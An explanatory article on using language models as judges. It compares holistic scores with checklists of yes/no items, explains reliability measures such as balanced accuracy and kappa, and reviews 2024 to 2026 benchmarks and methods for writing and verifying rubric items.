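# Splitting LLM Evaluation into Checklists and Graphs of Small Judgements, and Whether It Makes Weaker Judge Models Reliable

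## One overall score or many small questions

Large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce far more text than people can read and mark. Companies that build on these models, and researchers who compare them, therefore often use a second model, called a judge, to do the marking. This practice is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge". Judging is ordinary text generation. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes how an evaluator combines the text to be marked with a prompt containing instructions, the judge continues the combined text, and the evaluator takes a score, a choice or a label from the continuation.

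Most evaluators ask the judge model for one overall judgement. An alternative, called decomposition, is to ask it many narrow questions and combine the answers by a fixed rule. Supporters expect this to improve grading, and some also expect a small, cheap model to answer narrow questions well enough to replace a large one.

### Holistic scoring

Holistic scoring means asking the judge for one overall score or preference in a single call. In the pointwise form, the judge scores a single response on a scale such as 1 to 5, 1 to 10 or 0 to 100. In the pairwise form, it compares two responses to the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie.

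*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of LLM judges, describes the trade-off between comparing answers in pairs and scoring each one separately. Ten systems make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950. Single scores avoid this growth, but they can miss small differences between two good answers, and they shift more when the evaluator changes the judge model. The study's best-known result is that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as two humans agreed with each other. But when the researchers presented two very similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 gave consistent results in only 65% of cases, and the other two judges did worse.

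### A support reply, graded twice

In an invented example, a customer tells an online shop that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. Under the shop's policy, refunds for damaged goods take ten working days, and the customer can throw the broken item away. The shop's chatbot replies with an apology and a promise of a full refund in three working days, but the reply omits what to do with the kettle.

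The evaluator gives a judge the policy, the message and the reply, and asks for a score out of 10. The judge returns 7. The evaluator could instead ask the same judge five narrow questions, called items, which usually have yes-or-no answers. The judge's answer to an item is called a verdict.

| Item | Judge's verdict | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply acknowledge that the kettle arrived broken? | Yes | Yes |
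| Does the reply promise a full refund? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the reply give the refund time in the policy? | Yes | No |
| Does the reply explain what to do with the broken kettle? | No | No |
| Is the reply polite? | Yes | Yes |

A checklist is a flat set of items like this one, with a formula for combining the verdicts. The simplest formula is the share of yes verdicts, which is 80% here; correct verdicts would have given 60%. The 80% isn't obviously a better grade than 7 out of 10, but unlike the 7, the checklist shows a support manager which item lost the reply points. The manager can also check the verdict on refund time against the policy in a few seconds.

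The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) places "analytic" grading between holistic scores and yes/no items. In analytic grading, the judge scores several dimensions, such as clarity and accuracy, each on its own scale. With yes/no items, the judge only has to decide whether a quality is present, not how much of it there is.

### Why evaluators split the score

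It is an old complaint that overall scores lose detail, but evaluators also have trouble with the numbers. In *CheckEval*, Lee, Kim and colleagues attribute the low agreement among judge models to subjective criteria combined with Likert scales, the numbered scales used in questionnaires. A judge has to decide what "good" means and what separates a 7 from an 8, and two models may decide both differently.

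A judge using a ten-point scale can also distinguish fewer than ten levels of quality. *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026) describes a test on the ELITR-Bench benchmark in which GPT-4 scored responses from 1 to 10. When compared with human scores, GPT-4's scores fell into only three distinguishable groups: 1 to 2, 3 to 5, and 6 to 10. The kettle reply's 7 would mean about the same as a 10 if it came from such a judge.

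Narrow questions also help human graders agree. In *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024), three experts graded five models' responses to 50 instructions, first with an overall score from 1 to 5 and then with yes/no questions about each requirement. Their agreement on which of two models had done better rose from 0.284 with overall scores to 0.532 with yes/no questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

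*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, reports a larger gain in agreement between language-model judges. Replacing free-form scores with a checklist for each question, fixed before grading began, raised the correlation between judges from 0.35 to 0.82. *OpenBioRQ* attributes the gain to every judge applying the same criteria. Some of that gain is close to automatic, because judges answering the same narrow questions have less room to differ. The benchmark's designers left agreement with human experts for later work.

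Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split machine-written biographies into atomic facts, short statements that each hold one piece of information, and computed the share that Wikipedia supported. They used such a small unit because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. In 2024, Qin and colleagues applied the idea to instructions, and experts turned 500 of them into 2,250 yes/no questions. TICK, from the same year, used a language model to generate the checklist from the instruction, according to *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025). RocketEval, which generates yes/no items and then reweights them, followed in 2025. In February 2025, the evaluation software DeepEval added a metric in which one answer decides the next question, as its developer, Ip, describes in the blog post *How I Built Deterministic LLM Evaluation Metrics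 for DeepEval*. By March 2026, there was a software library of checklist methods, *AutoChecklist* (2026).

### Three meanings of "reliable"

People who call a judge reliable may mean that it repeats its verdicts, that other judges agree with it, or that its verdicts are correct. The kettle reply shows that a judge can be reliable in the first two senses but not the third. Suppose the evaluator puts the item about refund time to the judge fifty times and gets yes every time, and four other models also always return yes. Every verdict is wrong, because the reply promises three days and the policy allows ten. The models may all repeat this mistake because three days is a plausible refund time and they don't check it against the policy.

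Real judge models can score consistently and still agree poorly with humans. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average score of nine human markers were only 0.275 and 0.340, respectively. The humans agreed with one another almost completely, so noise in their scores can't explain the low correlations. LLaMA-3-8B also scored 23 points too high on average. All the answers came from GPT-2, a very small, old model, so the exact figures may not hold for the fluent text that judges usually grade.

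Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 judges in *Reliability without Validity* and identified position bias as one source of consistent error. A judge that always picked the first answer, for example, would always repeat its verdicts. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 out of 1 for repeating their own pairwise verdicts, but both were strongly influenced by an answer's position in the prompt. Qwen 3 8B favoured one of the two positions about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for an unbiased judge.

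A judge may also give a different verdict when it sees the same pair of answers again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge 29 pairs of answers, 50 times per pair, at the default randomness setting. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its majority verdict for that pair, and the two models agreed on 76% of the pairs. The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, so this is a hard test.

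Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than it seems, because models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 sentence pairs, deciding whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The majority of 100 human labels served as the correct answer for each pair. All nine models were wrong together on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, and Kohli estimates that the nine votes carried about as much information as two independent ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also reports that when grading against a rubric (a set of written criteria), two different kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the labels.

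A better way to check correctness is to change the response and see whether the verdict changes when it should. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) require a judge to keep its verdict when an edit doesn't affect the relevant quality, and to change it when a small edit does. Judges that did well on the first requirement, averaging 0.945, scored an average of 0.319 on the second. In the kettle example, the evaluator would change "three" to "ten" in the reply. The correct answer would then change from no to yes, but the judge in the example returns yes both times.

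With checklists, agreement between judges rose from 0.35 to 0.82 in *OpenBioRQ* and by an average of 0.45 across evaluator models in *CheckEval* (2024). These figures don't measure whether the verdicts are right, but *CheckEval* separately reports a strong correlation with human judgements.

### How to measure a judge

Measuring correctness requires trusted labels, usually human ones. Suppose people check the refund time in 100 of the chatbot's replies and find it right in 90 and wrong in 10. One judge returns yes on every reply. A second judge returns yes on 81 of the 90 correct replies and 2 of the 10 incorrect ones.

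| Measure | Always-yes judge | Careful judge |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | 100% | 90% |
| False-positive rate | 100% | 20% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 89% |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 85% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.53 |

The true-positive rate is the share of real yes cases on which the judge returns yes, and the false-positive rate is the share of real no cases on which it returns yes. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the labels. F1 combines the true-positive rate with precision, the share of the judge's yes verdicts that are right. Both accuracy and F1 rank the useless judge higher here. F1 ignores correctly rejected cases, so it depends on which answer counts as "positive". If the evaluator counts a wrong refund time as the positive case, the useless judge's F1 is 0 and the other judge's is 0.59.

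Balanced accuracy is the average of the judge's success rates on the two kinds of case: for the careful judge, 90% on the real yes cases and 80% on the real no cases. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend it for choosing judges, and their reason is a short derivation. Let x be the true share of a chatbot's replies that pass an item, and let TPR and FPR be the judge's true- and false-positive rates. The judge will then report a pass rate of

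TPR · x + FPR · (1 − x).

If a second chatbot's true pass rate is higher by Δx, the reported difference is (TPR − FPR) · Δx. For the careful judge, that factor is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, so it reports a real gap of ten points as seven. For the always-yes judge, the factor is zero, so it reports no gap. Balanced accuracy is this factor rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The choice of measure can change which judge is selected. In one case from Collot and colleagues, where 8.3% of responses broke a safety rule, a judge that caught 57% of the violations had higher accuracy than one that caught 76%.

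Kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. It equals (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected from how often each side answers yes and no. The careful judge and the human labels agree on 89% of replies, and chance alone would give 76.4%, so kappa is 0.53. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to more than two raters and to ordered scores. Norman and colleagues calculate that 85% agreement on MT-Bench, a widely used set of human preferences, corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. With two equally common answers, 85% agreement would give 0.70, so part of the drop probably comes from ties, which their agreement figure leaves out. Collot and colleagues object that kappa, like accuracy, depends on how common each answer is, and that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the true answer is known.

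Scores on a scale need another tool. Spearman correlation compares two orderings, and runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. A judge that adds two points to every reply still gets a perfect 1. (Tiwari's figures above are Pearson correlations, which measure how close the paired scores lie to a straight line.)

It also matters whether the evaluator is ranking whole systems or judging single replies. *When AIs Judge AIs* (Yu, 2025) cites Spearman correlations of 0.8 to 0.9 between GPT-4's judgements and aggregate human preferences. A correlation between orderings of whole systems, called a ranking correlation, can hide errors on single replies because they can cancel out in the averages. Instance-level agreement is a stricter test because it measures how often judge and human labels match on single responses or pairs. A shop that uses a judge to decide whether to send a particular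 reply to a customer needs instance-level agreement.

### Why anyone would use a weak judge

A weak judge is one that agrees with human labels clearly less often than the best available judges on the same task, usually because it is a small model. The gap varies by task. In the comparison by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B reached a kappa of 0.41 on MT-Bench, while Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, reached 0.49. On JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness in areas such as mathematics and coding, Qwen reached 0.29 and Claude reached 0.88.

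One reason to accept a weak judge is that it is cheaper. At the April 2026 prices in the same study, a million tokens of input (tokens are the word fragments that models read) cost $5.00 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.20 with Qwen 3 8B, a ratio of 25 to 1. Decomposition reduces this saving. If Qwen checks five items in five separate calls, it reads the reply five times, and the ratio of input costs falls to about 5 to 1 compared with a single Opus call.

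The other reason is privacy. A hospital or bank may have to keep its records on its own machines, so it cannot use a judge that runs on another company's servers. Large models with downloadable weights need expensive hardware, so an organisation that has to judge its text locally will often have only a small model available.

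## Writing the questions

Before a judge can check the kettle reply, someone has to decide which parts of the refund policy a reply must get right and write a yes/no question for each. A manager could do this by hand for one policy, but for a benchmark with thousands of different requests, researchers often have a model write the questions.

### What makes a good item

The manager's first attempt might be "Does the reply deal correctly with the refund and the kettle?" The reply promises the right amount but gives the wrong time and leaves out the kettle, so neither yes nor no is very useful. Splitting the question gives separate items for the amount, the time and the kettle.

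The item about time then reads "Does the reply give the refund time in the policy?" It tests a single property, but the judge still has to find the time in the policy and compare it with the reply, and in the example it got this wrong. A better version is "Does the reply say that the refund takes ten working days?", which the judge can answer from the reply alone.

In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) include repairs like these in their instructions to the model that writes the items. Their example of a bad item is "Mentions the capital city of Canada", and the good version adds that the capital is Ottawa. Stating the answer in the item matters most when the judge sees little else, as in *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), where the judge receives only the response and one item, without the user's request.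 *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) applies the same rule to culture, since no judge can fairly apply an item that relies on a native speaker's knowledge unless the item spells that knowledge out.

The repair puts knowledge the judge would otherwise need into the question, so whoever writes the question must have that knowledge. Someone also has to rewrite the question when the policy changes, for example if the shop cuts the refund time to seven days.

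Items should also be independent of each other. If the manager adds "Does the reply avoid promising a refund within a week?", the kettle reply loses two points for one mistake. Shen and colleagues derive a limit on how often a checklist picks the worse of two responses, which shows what overlap costs. In the simplest case, there are m items with equal weights, each favours the better response by the same average margin μ, and each has noise of variance σ². If the noise in any two items has correlation ρ, the chance of a wrong pick is at most

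exp(−(μ² / 2σ²) · m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)).

The last fraction is the number of independent items equivalent to the list. With ρ = 0.2, seven items are equivalent to about 3.2 independent items and twenty to about 4.2, and the number cannot exceed 5 however long the list is.

Advice on checklist length varies. A prompt in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) specifies five to seven items of under 45 words each. Tkachenko and colleagues want as few items as the task needs, and none that every existing model would pass. Leaving out such items makes sense for ranking models, but probably not for the shop. An item about the refund amount is worth having even if 99% of replies pass it, because it catches the ones that promise the wrong sum.

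### One list for everything, or a new list each time

An evaluator can use the same list of questions for every response or write a new one for each request. A fixed list is easier to check because an expert only has to read it once. But its questions have to fit every request, so they tend to be general. A list written for one request can ask about details such as the ten working days, but this makes supervision much harder, since nobody will read thousands of lists.

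*AutoChecklist*, the software library by Zhou and Tan, sorts published methods for generating checklists into five types. The last column shows how each type applies to the shop.

| Method | List | Starting material | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | New for each request | The request, sometimes with a reference answer | A model turns one customer's message into items |
| Contrastive | New for each request | Better and worse answers to the request | A model looks for what separates a good reply from a bad one |
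| Inductive | Fixed | Feedback on many past responses | A model groups a year of complaints into items |
| Deductive | Fixed | Quality dimensions that experts have defined | A model breaks "accuracy" and "courtesy" into items |
| Interactive | Fixed | People and models thinking aloud as they grade | A model builds items from managers' spoken comments |

TICK and RocketEval are direct methods, and CheckEval is deductive. OpenRubrics (2025) is contrastive. A model writes items from a preferred and a rejected answer, and the pipeline removes items that don't agree with the known preference.

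Generation is the first of the library's three stages. Optional refiners then merge near-duplicates, filter out items that are too general or too specific, test whether a model can apply each item, and pick a short subset. Finally, the scorer sends the items to the judge, either all in one call or one per call, and combines the verdicts. Users can pair any generator with any scorer.

Zhou and Tan tested the direct and contrastive methods on 100 pairs from RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known preferences. GPT-5 mini wrote the checklist items and GPT-5 judged the responses. With the direct lists, the preferred response scored higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10 and the same in 15. With the contrastive lists, it scored higher in 70, lower in 16 and the same in 14, so the extra step of comparing answers brought no visible benefit here.

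Zhou and Tan also compared fixed and new lists on 100 authors' replies to peer reviews at a machine-learning conference. Only the fixed lists significantly predicted whether a reviewer would change their rating, scoring 0.67 and 0.63 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. But the direct method, which writes a new list each time, was best at separating accepted papers from rejected ones. This is too little evidence to choose between fixed and new lists, and Furuhashi and colleagues, whom Zhou and Tan cite, found that checklists don't consistently help.

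As a compromise, *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps a fixed bank of about 1,000 items and trains a small selector to pick six for each request. An expert could in principle review the whole bank, though it would take a long time.

### Splitting and filtering a draft

A model's first draft of a list tends to be too general. Shen and colleagues' method, recursive rubric decomposition, works on the draft in a loop:

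1. A model reads the request and eight sample responses, four from GPT-4o and four from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and proposes a first list.
2. A judge applies every item to the eight responses. If more than two pass an item, it is too coarse to tell them apart, and the model writes two narrower items.
3. A model checks each new item for overlap. It rejects an item if an existing one covers at least 70% of its meaning, or if the new item only narrows or broadens an old one.
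4. A model checks for conflicts, such as one item requiring what another forbids. Limits of 120 and 150 words don't conflict, since a short response can meet both.
5. The method compares responses from a weak model, Llama 3 8B, with responses from GPT-4o. If an item favours the weak model, its verdicts probably point the wrong way, and the method drops it.
6. The loop repeats until it has rejected 15 proposals.

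On JudgeBench, the lists grew from an average of 7.4 items to about 20. A final stage gives correlated items less weight.

The fifth step relies on the stronger model usually giving the better response. Shen and colleagues accept that this can fail where people prefer caution, brevity or a refusal, and recommend turning the check off there.

The method was tested on 350 JudgeBench pairs, with each judge also writing its own items. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which the judge picked the correct response.

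| Source of the items | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| No items | 55.6 | 57.4 |
| Request only | 42.9 | 41.5 |
| Request and sample responses | 66.8 | 56.0 |
| Recursive method, equal weights | 70.0 | 61.1 |
| Recursive method, adjusted weights | 73.3 | 64.8 |

Compared with using no checklist items, items written from the request alone lowered scores by 13 points for GPT-4o and 16 for Llama. GPT-4o's biggest gain came from seeing sample responses, before any splitting. When those samples came only from GPT-4o, its best score fell from 73.3% to 62.3%. JudgeBench questions have right answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the stronger model, so a likely explanation is that Gemini's samples put correct content into the items. If so, part of the improvement came from giving the judge a stronger model's knowledge through the checklist.

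The loop can also add items that conflict with the user's request. One user in Shen and colleagues' examples wanted a sales email for a website-speed service, as short as possible. The first list had seven items, including a limit of 100 words and a ban on technical jargon. The final list has 30 items. It drops the word limit and adds items for an analogy, a metaphor or story, case studies, statistics and the technologies used, such as caching. One item still covers brevity, but no short email could pass the other 29. Two items on search rankings have nearly the same wording, so the overlap check missed at least one pair.

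Another approach is to generate the items once and remove the bad ones after grading. In *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 write 12,920 items for 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, and three judges used them to grade 16 models. They then removed items that every model passed or every model failed, items that the two best models failed and the worst passed, and items whose verdicts changed when a judge repeated them. This removed 34.9% of the items and left 8,408. The average gap between neighbouring models rose by 47%, mostly because the scores were divided by fewer items. Dividing the same differences by 8,408 instead of 12,920 would raise every gap by 54%.

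*Rubricon*, from October 2026, adds a search for what the list has missed. One model writes a deliberately bad response that the current items might not catch, and later a response meant to satisfy all of them. A second model, which hasn't seen the list, looks for faults in each response, and these faults become new items. Across four benchmarks, rankings from the resulting lists had an average correlation of 0.428 with rankings from expert-written lists, compared with 0.393 for recursive decomposition. That is still far from matching the experts, and Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the generated items.

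### Model authors and human authors

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of question writers. It uses 1,147 pairs of responses with known human preferences, chosen to be hard. In many pairs, the worse response is at least one and a half times as long as the better one, has better formatting or sounds more confident. In others, the reasoning contains errors that don't show in the final answer.

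Experts then wrote two to ten yes/no items for each request, usually four to six. They worked from the request alone so that they couldn't fit the items to the preferred response. Two people independently wrote a list for each request, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists.

Zhang and colleagues ran the same judges with no items, with items each judge wrote itself, and with the experts' items. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge agreed with the human preference, where guessing would give 50%.

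| Judge | No items | Own items | Expert items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Every judge scored at least 22 points higher with items written by experts than with items it wrote itself. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest judge, scored 13 points higher with expert items than Gemini 3 Pro did with its own, but it remained at least nine points behind every other judge using the same expert items.

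Human graders also did worse with the models' items. On a sample of 100 pairs, they were right 92% of the time with the expert items and 61% with items Gemini had written. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at around 57% however many lists it generated, but reached 75.4% with two expert items picked at random.

In one request, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The experts' items check whether the response points out the missing rate and asks for it, while the model's items check the calculation. A response that invents a rate of 3% therefore passes the model's list, and one that asks for the rate fails. The judge may answer all the model's items correctly and still prefer the wrong response.

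Overall, the five published methods that Zhang and colleagues examined recovered between 26% and 54% of the experts' items. More than half of each method's items matched nothing on the experts' lists. Zhang and colleagues call these unmatched items hallucinations, which seems harsh, since an expert could leave out a reasonable question.

The size of the gap depends on which pairs are tested. Zhang and colleagues picked pairs where appearances mislead, and most pairs aren't like that. But on broader benchmarks, a judge can do worse with items it wrote itself than with none. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% across three such benchmarks with no items and 78.5% with its own.

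Sun and colleagues also have the best evidence that people don't need to write the items by hand. They showed a model pairs of responses with a known preference and asked which criterion distinguishes the two, then trained the selector and a weight for each item on about 36,600 such pairs. On *RubricBench*, GPT-OSS-120B reached 82.8% with the learned items and 83.1% with the experts' items in the same setup. GPT-4o-mini reached 80.3% with the learned items, up from 51.8% with items it wrote itself.

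This is a strong result for a small judge, but the wording of the items explains only part of it. When Sun and colleagues gave the six selected items equal weights, accuracy fell to 64.3%. Most of the gain over self-written items therefore depends on the learned weights, which come from human preferences. The method saves the expert's time but needs a large number of judgements from other people. The training pairs came from one of the collections behind *RubricBench*, although Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text.

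*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) compared rubrics for research questions head to head. Its automated method won 70% of its matches, while human-written rubrics won 28%. These win rates don't measure how accurately a judge grades with the rubrics, but they suggest that a careful pipeline can write better rubrics than a hurried expert. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of office work, uses both models and people. Three models independently draft items from a task description that already contains the right answer and the common errors, then a person selects the best items and settles conflicts.

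So a weak judge can do much better with good items, but a strong model, an expert or a large set of human preferences has to supply them. Whether this saves money depends on how often the evaluator can reuse a list. The shop can pay its manager to write a dozen items once and have a small model apply them to every refund reply. But a general chatbot gets a different request each time. If a strong model has to write a new list for a single response, the evaluator has already paid for a call to a model that could have graded the response itself. The cost is easier to justify on a benchmark like *Prosa*, where 16 models answer the same requests and share each list.

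## How a judge answers one question

The manager's improved item, "Does the reply say that the refund takes ten working days?", helps only if the judge answers it correctly. A checklist score combines many such answers, so its accuracy depends on how the judge reaches each verdict and how often that verdict is right.

### One judging call

The evaluator's program first assembles a prompt. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a test of judges on single items, puts the user's request, the response and one item into the prompt and asks the judge for a short explanation before its verdict.

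The program then has to extract the verdict from the judge's reply, so many evaluators require a fixed format. In *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, five judge models fill in a set data structure, and the program repeats a failed call up to three times. Missing or mismatched fields made about 9.7% of the verdicts unusable in *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), which had 14 models judge feedback on students' programs. The problem seems smaller with a simple format. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models graded essays, and the program could read all their scores.

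The evaluator also chooses which answers to allow. The simplest option is yes or no, but some items don't apply to every response. "Does the reply explain how to send the item back?" makes sense for an unwanted kettle, but not for a broken one that the customer can throw away. A "no" would take a point off the reply for leaving out something the customer doesn't need, so the evaluator can add "not applicable" as a third answer. Judges rarely choose it. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, three LLM judges each answered about 5,000 items and chose "cannot assess" or "not applicable" between 12 and 29 times, though most of the items probably did apply.

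A graded scale allows partial credit, but it brings back the problem of deciding what each level means. Sunkavalli's 12 judges ranked essays about equally well, with correlations to human scores between 0.47 and 0.56. But the average scores of the harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. That is an average of 44 points on each of the five graded criteria, more than one full level. On one set of chatbot replies in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, always giving the same rating matched the human rating 60% of the time, while the three LLM judges matched it between 39% and 55% of the time.

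### Keeping the uncertainty

A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. If the prompt asks for only "yes" or "no", the evaluator can read the probabilities of those two words. Dividing by their sum leaves out the probability that went to other words:

p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

Suppose another judge reads the kettle reply. On the item about refund time, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.54 and "no" 0.36, and the other 0.10 goes to words such as "The". Then p is 0.54 / 0.90, or 0.60. On the item about a full refund, "yes" gets 0.97 and "no" 0.01, so p is 0.99. A checklist that counts verdicts treats the two items alike, because "yes" is the most likely answer to both. A checklist that uses p adds 0.60 and 0.99 instead, and the manager can see which verdict to check first. The evaluator can also change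 the cut-off. If a wrong refund time is expensive, the shop could require p to be at least 0.8 on that item, and the kettle reply would fail.

Some companies don't let users see these probabilities. The evaluator can then ask the judge the same question several times and count the yes answers, which costs more. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated calls made a judge's scores more stable without making them as accurate as a trained human's. Knowing p doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since the judge in the first kettle example would have a p close to 1 on the refund time and still be wrong.

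Asking for an explanation first also makes p harder to interpret. Once a judge has written an argument for "yes", the next word is very likely to be "yes", so p mostly measures whether the verdict fits the argument. But explanations improve accuracy. In a comparison by Pan and colleagues, explanations raised the balanced accuracy of two judges by 7 to 9 points. An evaluator who wants both accuracy and a meaningful probability can sample several explanations and count how many end in "yes".

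### Models trained only to choose

A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares two of them, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three of the cheaper LLM judges. The main tests ran in September 2026, and the researchers added Decider in October. All five judges answered the same 5,003 items on texts from seven public benchmarks with human labels. The decision models read all of a text's items at once, while the LLM judges answered one item per call.

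The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on the two data sets with only yes/no items, followed by the cost and time for all 5,003 items.

| Judge | Chemistry answers | Health advice | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 81.0 | 77.1 | $0.06 | 29 seconds |
| Decider | 80.3 | 75.4 | $0.06 | about 2.5 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.8 | 70.4 | $1.84 | 14 minutes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.1 | 79.6 | $20.59 | 16 minutes |
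| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 79.2 | 76.4 | $4.18 | 105 minutes |

Across all nine data sets, Jev was significantly better than an LLM judge in four of 27 comparisons and significantly worse in four. Decider was better in eight and worse in five. The LLM judges cost between 29 and 357 times as much as the decision models for roughly the same accuracy.

The probabilities were also fairly informative on the yes/no items. Given a random true yes case and a random true no case, Jev gave the yes case the higher probability 80% to 86% of the time. Its probabilities were off by 6 to 10 percentage points on average. Decider's probabilities were about as good on the chemistry answers but overconfident on the health advice, where they were off by 15 points on average.

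Decision models mostly make the same mistakes as LLM judges, even though they work very differently. On the 84 wrong verdicts on graded data sets that Jev was most confident about, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. For Decider's most confident errors, the figure was 86.5%, against 48% expected. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 95% of Jev's errors.

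Some of these errors are debatable. Several people had rated the text for 72 of Jev's confident errors, and they disagreed with one another on 62 of them, so the judges' answers may have matched a reasonable minority view. Still, the shared errors limit what an evaluator gains by combining judges, whether by averaging their verdicts or by sending only Jev's uncertain verdicts to an LLM judge. The second method gained at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the best possible cut-off, because the LLM judge rarely corrected Jev's errors.

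Decision models don't seem to be less biased than LLM judges either. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports twelve bias tests that alter the judge's input and count how many verdicts change beyond chance. The median decision model changed 11.5 verdicts in 100, compared with 9.7 for the median LLM judge of 2026.

### How often a single verdict is right

Two benchmarks from 2026 test judges on single yes/no items. Both report balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%.

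RubricEval starts from 20,685 items written or checked by people, each paired with a real model response. Pan and colleagues then looked for the difficult ones:

1. Four models answered each full checklist in one call. The researchers dropped every item on which all four agreed.
2. The four models answered each remaining item separately, with an explanation. Items on which they now agreed became the easy set, with 2,034 items.
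3. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the explanations for the rest. Items on which these two agreed became the hard set, with 1,452 items.

The labels for these 3,486 items therefore come from models. Two people checked a sample of 160 and agreed with 85% of the labels.

| Judge | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 | not tested |
| Qwen3 8B | 81.7 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 84.4 | 56.0 |
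| Qwen3 235B | 89.9 | 63.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.6 | 75.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | 83.0 |

GPT-4o did little better than guessing on the hard set, although many benchmarks have used it as their judge. Most checklist items are easier than those in the hard set, because the selection removed items on which four models agreed at once. At least one of the four models got each remaining item wrong, which partly explains why one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored only 55.7. The top score was 84.8, from o3, which helped set the labels.

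*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced RuVerBench, a benchmark of 2,458 items. Of these, 1,615 concern research reports, which average 7,100 tokens. The other 843 concern step-by-step records of a model working on a programming task, which average 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people labelled every item separately and agreed on 90.4%, then settled the rest. The researchers had already removed about 6% of the source items because they were ambiguous.

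| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.9 | 77.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6 | 72.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |

Here, the best judges are about as accurate as people, but small judges vary widely. On the research reports, Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, was close to guessing, while Qwen3.5 9B, a newer model of nearly the same size, was within seven points of the best judge. On the much longer coding records, Qwen3.5 9B was 18 points behind.

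Peng and colleagues read the strongest judges' incorrect verdicts and found two common mistakes. A judge may accept a response that meets only part of the requirement, or it may add a requirement that the item doesn't contain. On coding records, GPT-5.4 often demanded steps that were optional or that applied only under conditions that hadn't arisen, which is what the "not applicable" verdict is for.

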